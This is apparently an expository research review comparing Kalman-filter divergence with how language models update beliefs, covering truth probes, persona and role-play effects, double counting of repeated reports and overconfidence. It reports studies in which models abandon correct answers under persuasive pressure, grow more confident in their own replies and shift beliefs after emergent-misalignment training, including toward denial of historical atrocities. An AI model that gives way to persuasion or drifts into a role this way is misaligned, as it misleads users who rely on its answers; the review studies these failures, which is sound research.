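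*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models whose developers censored certain topics, which makes for a more natural test than models built for an experiment. The researchers chose the layer and the pair of instructions for each probe by trying many combinations on questions with known answers. This is reasonable, but it relies on those questions resembling the censored ones.

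### Adding a premise

Researchers can test how a truth probe responds to new evidence by placing a premise before the statement it scores. Schouten and colleagues did this with several open models from 2023 and 2024. In one prompt, they told the model that it was looking at a picture and that "Four children are playing in some water" was a correct description. The probe then scored the claim that the children are wet. In other versions, they removed the premise, called it incorrect, replaced it with an unrelated one, or scrambled it into random characters.

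The table shows average results for Llama-2-7B from the most accurate logistic probe fitted to examples with premises. The science questions came from school tests.

| Premise | Supported claim, pictures | Contradicted claim, pictures | Supported claim, science | Contradicted claim, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Called correct | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
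| Called incorrect | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Premises labeled correct in the prompt moved the probe's output strongly in the right direction. The last row is more troubling, because calling the description wrong had more than three quarters of the effect of calling it correct. The model can't see the picture, so a statement that the description is wrong shouldn't make wet children much more probable. A small increase could be reasonable, because the description might be wrong only about the number of children. The result for science is easier to defend, because a model may know that New York is in the northern hemisphere regardless of the prompt.

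Irrelevant text also changed the probe's output. In a filter, an observation that is equally probable in every state leaves the belief unchanged. For the probe in the table, random characters had a little over half as much effect as the real premise, and unrelated premises had between 58 and 72 percent as much. For a probe fitted to science questions without premises, both kinds of irrelevant text had about as much effect as the real premise.

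Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for a premise toward "false" along the probe's direction. The probabilities of claims that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probabilities of claims it contradicted rose. So the direction has some role in how the model draws inferences, although shifts along the directions found by logistic probes, the most accurate kind in the table, had the smallest effect.

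This is the closest that work on truth probes has come to an updating test, but it tests only whether the belief changes in the right direction and in response to relevant premises. The correct size of the change is unknown because the prompt includes no information about how reliable its premises are.

When Qwen2.5-7B was asked to answer the same question again, without being given any evidence, the output of Tran's probe rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Tran therefore interprets the probe as measuring whether the model is keeping an answer, not whether the answer is true. The pattern held on new questions for this model but not for four others.

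### Truth scores that reverse

The most striking failures happen within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in. They fitted a logistic probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones, using the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". With φ for the probe's score, they summarized its performance as a margin, summed over questions:

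margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer)]

The probe tends to rank factual answers above false ones when the margin is positive and below them when it is negative.

In a warm-up experiment, the prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The margin on general science questions soon became negative. The probe may have learned to identify the answer the prompt called for, which is the factual one in ordinary prompts. So the researchers fitted a new probe to both ordinary and opposite-day prompts and used it in their main experiments.

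They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras (energy centers in the body, according to some traditions) and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of each conversation became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

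| Questions | Accuracy of answers with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The chakra conversation is the stronger case because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. The effect was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in a smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

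CCS probes did no better. Lampinen and colleagues fitted 100 of them and kept the 70 that worked on general questions in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, many of those 70 did worse than chance even on general facts.

The effect of an intervention can also change with context. The researchers fitted another direction just before the answer and pushed the activations along it. This made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras in an empty prompt, but more likely to answer no after the chakra conversation. For questions about consciousness, the effect was the same in both contexts.

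### Changed belief, role-play or a changed probe

A reversed score could mean that the model has changed its belief, that it is playing a role, or that the probe no longer measures what it measured before.

A change of belief is the least likely explanation for Lampinen and colleagues' results. In another experiment, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A belief about the world shouldn't change just because the speaker does. The scores for chakras also moved partway back after one added exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies.

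Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play as the explanation. The scores changed much less after science-fiction stories, in which the pretense was explicit, than after conversations in which the model seemed to have taken a position itself. On the role-play view, the direction tracks something like what the current speaker treats as true. The speaker's outlook is part of the process that generates the text, and the conversation is strong evidence about that outlook. When the scores reverse, the model may therefore be correctly updating its estimate of the speaker's outlook, even though the new scores are badly wrong about chakras.

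The remaining possibility is that the conversation changes the activations so much that the probe's fixed weights now measure something else. To check this, *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring one frozen direction in every condition and reporting the results beside those of probes fitted separately in each condition. If the frozen direction reverses but a newly fitted probe still ranks new statements correctly, the model has kept the information and the old probe has stopped measuring it. For a conversation about chakras, this check would require enough questions about chakras to fit and test a probe.

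Role-play and a changed probe can also occur together. A probe that tracked the speaker's outlook from the start would look like a truth probe as long as the speaker was a truthful assistant.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared several ways of giving a model a character. They used 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, and false statements that each persona would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. They also had the model assert each false statement, and recorded how often it defended the statement when challenged and how often it relied on the statement in later reasoning.

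A prompt describing the persona made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the identity in every test, but its truth scores changed little. The table shows the results of training the same model further.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on the character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
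| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The last row uses different statements from the other two, and its shift applies to claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with them.

It is still the best evidence here of something like a changed belief, because the probe's readings, the model's defense of the claims and its later reasoning all changed together. Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the probe still measured the same thing. The truth direction had rotated by about 55 degrees at the layer they used, so they fitted a new probe to the misaligned model. The original model's probe showed an equal or larger shift, which means the result doesn't depend on the new probe. But the shift covers only a little over a quarter of the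 distance from false to true.

The weak effect of persona prompts seems to conflict with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. A prompt that openly assigns a character may work more like a science-fiction story than like a conversation that gradually leads the model into a role. The two experiments also used different models and questions, so a direct comparison would require testing both kinds of prompt on one model.

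### How truth probes score

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested truth probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes fitted to varied data gave consistent directions across subjects, and the results were especially encouraging for probes on single attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens. The four criteria do not test for calibrated uncertainty or updating.

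Truth probes do well on tracking for simple statements in ordinary contexts. Elsewhere, their failures are often worse than random errors, because a probe's answers can reverse, and the most confident ones are then the most misleading. Suppose a probe assigns its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 95 percent of the time. If a conversation reverses the probe, so that it is right only 5 percent of the time, its mean squared error will be about 18 times the predicted variance.

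There is little evidence about whether the models' own uncertainty is calibrated. The CCS loss rewards probabilities near 0 or 1 regardless of the evidence, and a supervised probe's calibration can come from its training labels rather than from the model. Lampinen and colleagues' margins and the AUROC values in many other experiments measure only how well a probe ranks or separates answers, so they can't show whether answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

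Updating is the weakest area. Relevant premises usually move the probes the right way, but some premises marked false in the prompt move them the same way, and irrelevant text moves them too. A better test would use a witness of known reliability. If a witness is right 80 percent of the time and the prior is 0.5, one report should raise the probability to 0.8, and a second, independent report from an equally reliable witness should raise it to 0.94. A word-for-word copy of the first report should leave it at 0.8. Researchers could run this test with invented facts, so that nothing in the model's training data bears on the answer.

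## Growing surer while growing more wrong

A filter that makes a large error can recover if it still gives enough weight to new readings. The worst failure is *divergence*, in which the error grows while the reported uncertainty stays small or shrinks. A diverging filter gives less and less weight to the readings that could correct it. Engineers ran into the problem soon after Rudolf Kalman published his filter in 1960. *Divergence in the Kalman Filter*, by Schlee, Standish and Toda, appeared in 1967, and Fitzgerald's *Divergence of the Kalman Filter* followed in 1971.

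### Divergence in numbers

Suppose a filter estimates a quantity that its designers assume is constant. Its prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor noise also has variance 1. The prior therefore counts as much as one reading, and after n readings the filter computes a variance of 1/(n + 1), whatever the readings were.

In fact, the quantity starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 at every step. The estimate is close to the average of all the readings so far, so it rises only half as fast. After n steps, the true value is 0.1n and the estimate averages 0.05n.

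| Readings | True value | Average estimate | Reported standard deviation | Average NEES | Average NIS of next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 29 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 0.18 | 64 | 3.3 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 2,450 | 26 |

After 99 readings, the estimate is 4.95 too low on average, but the filter computes a standard deviation of only 0.1. The next reading will move the estimate by only 1 percent of the innovation, so the filter falls further behind at every step.

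An engineer can detect the fault from the observations alone. The hundredth reading averages 10, which is 5.05 above the prediction. The filter predicts an innovation variance of 1.01, so the NIS averages (5.05² + 1.01) / 1.01, or about 26, when it should average 1. The NIS is much lower than the NEES because sensor noise makes up nearly all of the predicted variance. An engineer who looked only at the first few readings could easily miss the fault.

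### Copies and false information

Besides unmodeled change, counting the same evidence more than once can make a filter overconfident. Suppose a filter starts from a flat prior and uses one reading four times, as if four sensors had produced it. Its computed variance is 1/4, but the actual error variance is still 1, so the expected NEES is 4.

The error doesn't grow in that case, but it does with the prior from the last example, if that prior is correct. Using the reading once gives an expected squared error of 0.5, which matches the variance the filter reports. Using it four times moves the estimate too close to a noisy reading, so the expected squared error rises to 0.68 while the reported variance falls to 0.2. The innovations don't show this overconfidence, because each copy of the reading is close to an estimate that already includes the original. This makes the NIS too low, which looks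 like underconfidence.

A robot that builds a map as it moves can become more certain of something without data to justify it. The robot measures where doors and corners lie relative to itself, so every measurement would stay the same if someone shifted or turned the whole map with the robot in it. The measurements therefore can't reveal the map's absolute position or heading. Yet the standard filter calculates less and less uncertainty about them, as Barrau and Bonnabel (2016) explain in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*.

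The false information arises because the filter approximates the curved relationship between the state and the measurements with a straight line at its current estimate. The line changes whenever the estimate does.

A simplified version uses the sensor with an unknown constant offset, whose readings depend only on the sum of position and offset. Suppose the filter treats one reading as position plus offset, and the next as position plus 1.1 times the offset. Two readings of 13 then seem to show that the offset is 0, although a position of 8 and an offset of 5 would produce the same readings. Barrau and Bonnabel fix this by defining the error differently, so that the directions along which the data give no information stay the same at every step. They prove that their filter gains no information along those directions.

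### How firmly a model holds a belief

The constant-state filter diverges because its belief becomes harder to move with every reading. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to move a language model's belief. They distinguish a belief's *content*, which is what the model predicts now, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth. For an ideal observer of a coin, the weight is the number of tosses seen so far.

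For example, an ideal observer who has seen 48 heads in 64 tosses gives heads a probability of 0.74. If the next 16 tosses include only four heads, that probability falls to 0.65. It would fall to about 0.53 if the earlier belief had the weight of only 20 tosses, and to 0.70 if it had the weight of 151.

Those are close to the extremes that Li and colleagues found in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. When the prompt listed 64 tosses, the models counted them as 20 to 53 tosses. When the prompt gave only the totals, the models counted the same evidence as 9 to 151 tosses. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The three smallest models counted a summary as a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64.

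These models give too little weight to a listed record, which makes a belief easier to change than it should be, and can give too much weight to a summary, so their fault is not simply the filter's. Li and colleagues argue that the models store an answer without its evidence and work out its weight from the text each time they read it. When a model first wrote out the counts, it gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they were listed or summarized.

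A belief can be heavy without diverging, because an observer that updates slowly may still correctly report that its error could be large. This might also be true of the models whose updates shrank during games. The spread of Llama's forecasts even widened after a sudden change in a list of numbers, whereas a diverging observer's would narrow.

### Repeated reports

Language models often read several texts that derive from one source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models count such evidence more than once. A hidden fact was either 0 or 1, and two sources each issued three reports about it, each correct with probability 0.65. The researchers varied how strongly errors were correlated within each source, from independent reports to identical copies. They gave the models all the numbers needed to calculate the exact posterior.

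Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, and as one if they are copies. At two intermediate levels of dependence, they count as 1.70 and 1.27 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these intermediate values almost exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the reports too much weight at every level, and treated three copies as about 2.9 reports. Starting from even odds, that would raise the probability to 0.86 instead of the correct 0.65. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior.

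Double counting is therefore a fault in only some current models. Opus and Sol reasoned before they answered, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain much of the difference. All four models reported probabilities in text, and the prompt supplied the rules, so the results don't show how activations change when a model reads the same rumor three times.

Even an ideal reader can't always avoid the mistake without information about sources. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports' content can be right for both copies and independent reports. Two matching reports with an accuracy of 0.65 justify a probability of 0.65 if one is a copy and 0.78 if they are independent. A model that gives 0.78 for unlabeled copies may have reasonably guessed that they were independent.

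### A model's own words as evidence

A language model's output becomes part of its next input, so a model could treat its own choices as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of the expert's choices correctly infers that the prize is in whichever box the expert chooses.

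Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random. If it then treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. It will be wrong half the time. Its estimate diverges in a single step, with no new evidence, because its expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.5 while the variance implied by its probabilities falls from 0.25 to 0.

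The remedy is to treat the choice as an *intervention*, an action that gives no evidence about what came before it. The probability then stays at 0.5 until the box is open. Ortega and colleagues add that training can teach a system this distinction if it includes suitable feedback on the system's own actions. Their argument is about a perfect predictor of expert behavior, so experiments are needed to find out whether language models make this mistake.

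In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. The second prompt sometimes included advice attributed to an invented second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the prompt included no advice.

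Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer, measured from output probabilities, even though the answer added no information about the city. Uncertainty fell without a matching fall in error, which is half of the definition of divergence. However, when the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma's confidence in it fell by more than Bayes' rule implies.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each option of a multiple-choice question either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, changing only the answer's apparent author. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Across six open models, confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the model's own reply, depending on how the researchers asked, and calibration was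 worse.

The two-box example suggests one explanation. In the conversations used for training, the assistant's answers are usually good, so when an answer appears in the assistant's reply, that is evidence that it is right. It is no longer evidence when the model produces the answer itself or a researcher inserts it. But the models may simply have learned that assistants sound confident. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't measure how confidence changed over time.

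### Confidence over many turns

Longer conversations allow a more direct test of false information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of hints about a secret city or object and asked for a guess after each one. In some trials they replaced a real hint with an exchange that added no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes".

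In the city game, an empty hint raised the probability Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its guess being true from 74 to 85 percent, while a real hint raised it only to 83 percent. For Qwen2.5 72B, an empty hint raised the probability from 52 to 67 percent. The increases after empty hints look like the mapping filter's false gains, although "Yes" might be weak evidence that the earlier hints were reliable.

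The effect depended on the game and on the question. In the object game, the same measure fell by about four points on average after an empty hint. When the researchers asked whether the hints were *sufficient* to settle the answer, an empty hint often lowered the models' confidence. A single belief can't become both stronger and weaker after the same exchange, so at least some of these numbers measure something other than the strength of a belief.

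*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models generally gave the correct verdict on a scientific hypothesis a higher probability as real findings accumulated. The improvement was clear in 19 of 21 combinations of model and field. But the model whose beliefs moved most in response to evidence also had the least accurate probabilities, as measured by Brier score.

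Language models come closest to divergence under misleading pressure. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. They measured confidence as the average probability of the words in each answer. After one persuasive message, calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions, and the model became more overconfident. In 23.7 percent of the conversations where confidence rose, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

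In those conversations, the error grew while the reported uncertainty fell. A filter would do the same if someone tampered with its sensor and its designers had not allowed for tampering. However, the earlier and later confidence figures refer to different answers. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and later give "Sydney" 0.8, and an ordinary change of mind could produce the same pattern. The measure also depends on how predictable the wording is, so a short answer in a familiar form can score highly even if the model would readily abandon it.

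In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found large shifts of another kind. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 percent of political questions after reading long texts. The models' choices of tools also changed. Under persuasion, these changes kept growing in later rounds, after the stated positions had mostly settled.

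Most of these questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the error grew. The shifts also don't show that the models became surer. Debate moved GPT-5's agreement ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, an average of 29 points from where they started, but a shift of that size can weaken a view, as when a rating falls from 80 to 51.

Role-play is another possible explanation, as it was for the truth scores that reversed during conversations. A confident false answer may also be a plain error rather than divergence, which requires the gap between error and uncertainty to grow. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" for wrong answers that models give with low uncertainty, but a model can hold such an answer from the start.

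### Entrenchment during reasoning

A model that reasons at length adds its own arguments to its context, which could strengthen whatever view it started with. *Martingale Score* tests for this by measuring the slope of changes in belief against current beliefs. The slope should be zero. If it were 0.1 and the average belief were 0.5, a belief of 0.8 would rise by 0.03 at the next reasoning step. If the slope and average stayed the same, the belief would reach 0.98 after five steps.

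The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject when the models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts of real events and 0.10 for questions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Asking the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average.

A positive slope could mean that the first estimates were too cautious and that reasoning rightly moved them away from the middle. The forecasts provide some evidence against this, because the Brier score was worse in the combinations of model and instructions with steeper slopes. At a slope of about 0.04, the forecasts did worse than always answering 0.5. But this compares different models and instructions, so it doesn't show that the error grew as one model reasoned.

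The belief ratings also came from a separate model, GPT-4o, which read each stage of the reasoning and rated how strongly that stage supported a claim. Models learn from human writing, which tends to open tentatively and conclude firmly, so some of the slope may come from style.

None of these studies measured divergence in activations. Researchers could do so by adapting the experiment in which Llama read numbers drawn from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean that rises by 10 with each number. This is the same ratio of drift to noise as in the filter example, and the slow change is harder to notice than a sudden jump from 300 to 700. They would then decode the estimated mean and its uncertainty after every number and check whether the NEES rose as the list grew.

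### The engineers' remedies

The simplest remedy for unmodeled change is to add *process noise*, which makes the filter account for possible drift in the state. Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that engineers often use it as a "fudge factor" for errors in their models. Suppose the designers in the rising-quantity example allow for random drift with a variance of 0.05 per step. The reported variance then settles at 0.2, and each reading moves the estimate by 20 percent of the innovation. The estimate lags by about 0.4 instead of 4.95, and the average NEES is about 1.4. But if the quantity is constant, the process noise keeps the filter from becoming as precise as it could.

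*Fading memory* has a similar effect. At each step, the filter multiplies its variance by a number slightly above 1, so old readings gradually lose influence. A factor of 1.25 gives the same 20 percent response.

Rejecting implausible readings protects a filter against a faulty sensor, but makes matters worse if the filter has already diverged. After 99 readings in the example, a rule that discards anything more than three standard deviations from the prediction would reject about 98 percent of genuine readings.

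Engineers use *covariance intersection* to combine estimates that may share evidence. It avoids overconfidence even when the correlation between the errors is unknown. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, the combined estimate also has a variance of 1. That is right if one estimate is a copy of the other, but too cautious if they are independent, in which case the combined variance would be 0.5.

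Remedies for language models involve similar compromises. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source only once. This moved Haiku's answers closer to the exact posterior when the reports were copies, but further from it when they were independent. Opus and Sol had given exact answers on independent reports, and following the instruction perfectly made those answers worse. Summarizing an old conversation is a crude way to make memory fade, but in the coin experiments a summary could make a belief either much easier or much harder to change.

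### Keeping the posterior outside the model

Another approach is to let ordinary software do the filtering. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) describe a program that computes the exact posterior and gives a language model only the resulting probabilities, without the history of observations. They tested it with GPT-4o on a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100.

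After one report, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average. After two matching reports, that door is safe with probability 0.97, and opening it gains 6.7 points on average. GPT-4o always acted on the first report when it played without the program, and it found the safe door in 32 of 40 games. With the program, it usually listened again first and found the safe door in 38 of 40.

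The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the same setup succeeded in only 21 of 25 games in a second run. In a larger task, a simulated attack on a computer network, the program did not clearly improve the score. But GPT-4o did use the probabilities. When the researchers stopped the program from updating on what it heard, the probability stayed at 0.5 and GPT-4o kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

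In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas monitors a model's reasoning with an external *particle filter*, which represents a distribution by many weighted guesses. A separate model scores each step, and the filter estimates whether the reasoning is going well. On school mathematics problems, the filter's calibration error was 0.111, compared with about 0.31 for the methods that were best at ranking answers.

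Neither result is evidence about the language model's own belief. The tiger program computes its posterior from the reports and the rules of the game, and would get the same answer if a coin toss chose the doors instead of the language model. Abbas's filter uses another model's scores of the written steps. A language model's prompt could contain a calibrated probability of 0.97 for one door while the model's activations still favored the other.

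The external filter can also become overconfident if its rules are wrong. Suppose listening is right only 60 percent of the time, but the program is still set to 85 percent. After two matching reports, it will give a probability of 0.97 that they are correct, instead of 0.69. Someone would have to compare the reports with the program's predictions to notice the error. Two successive reports would disagree 48 percent of the time instead of the predicted 25.5 percent.
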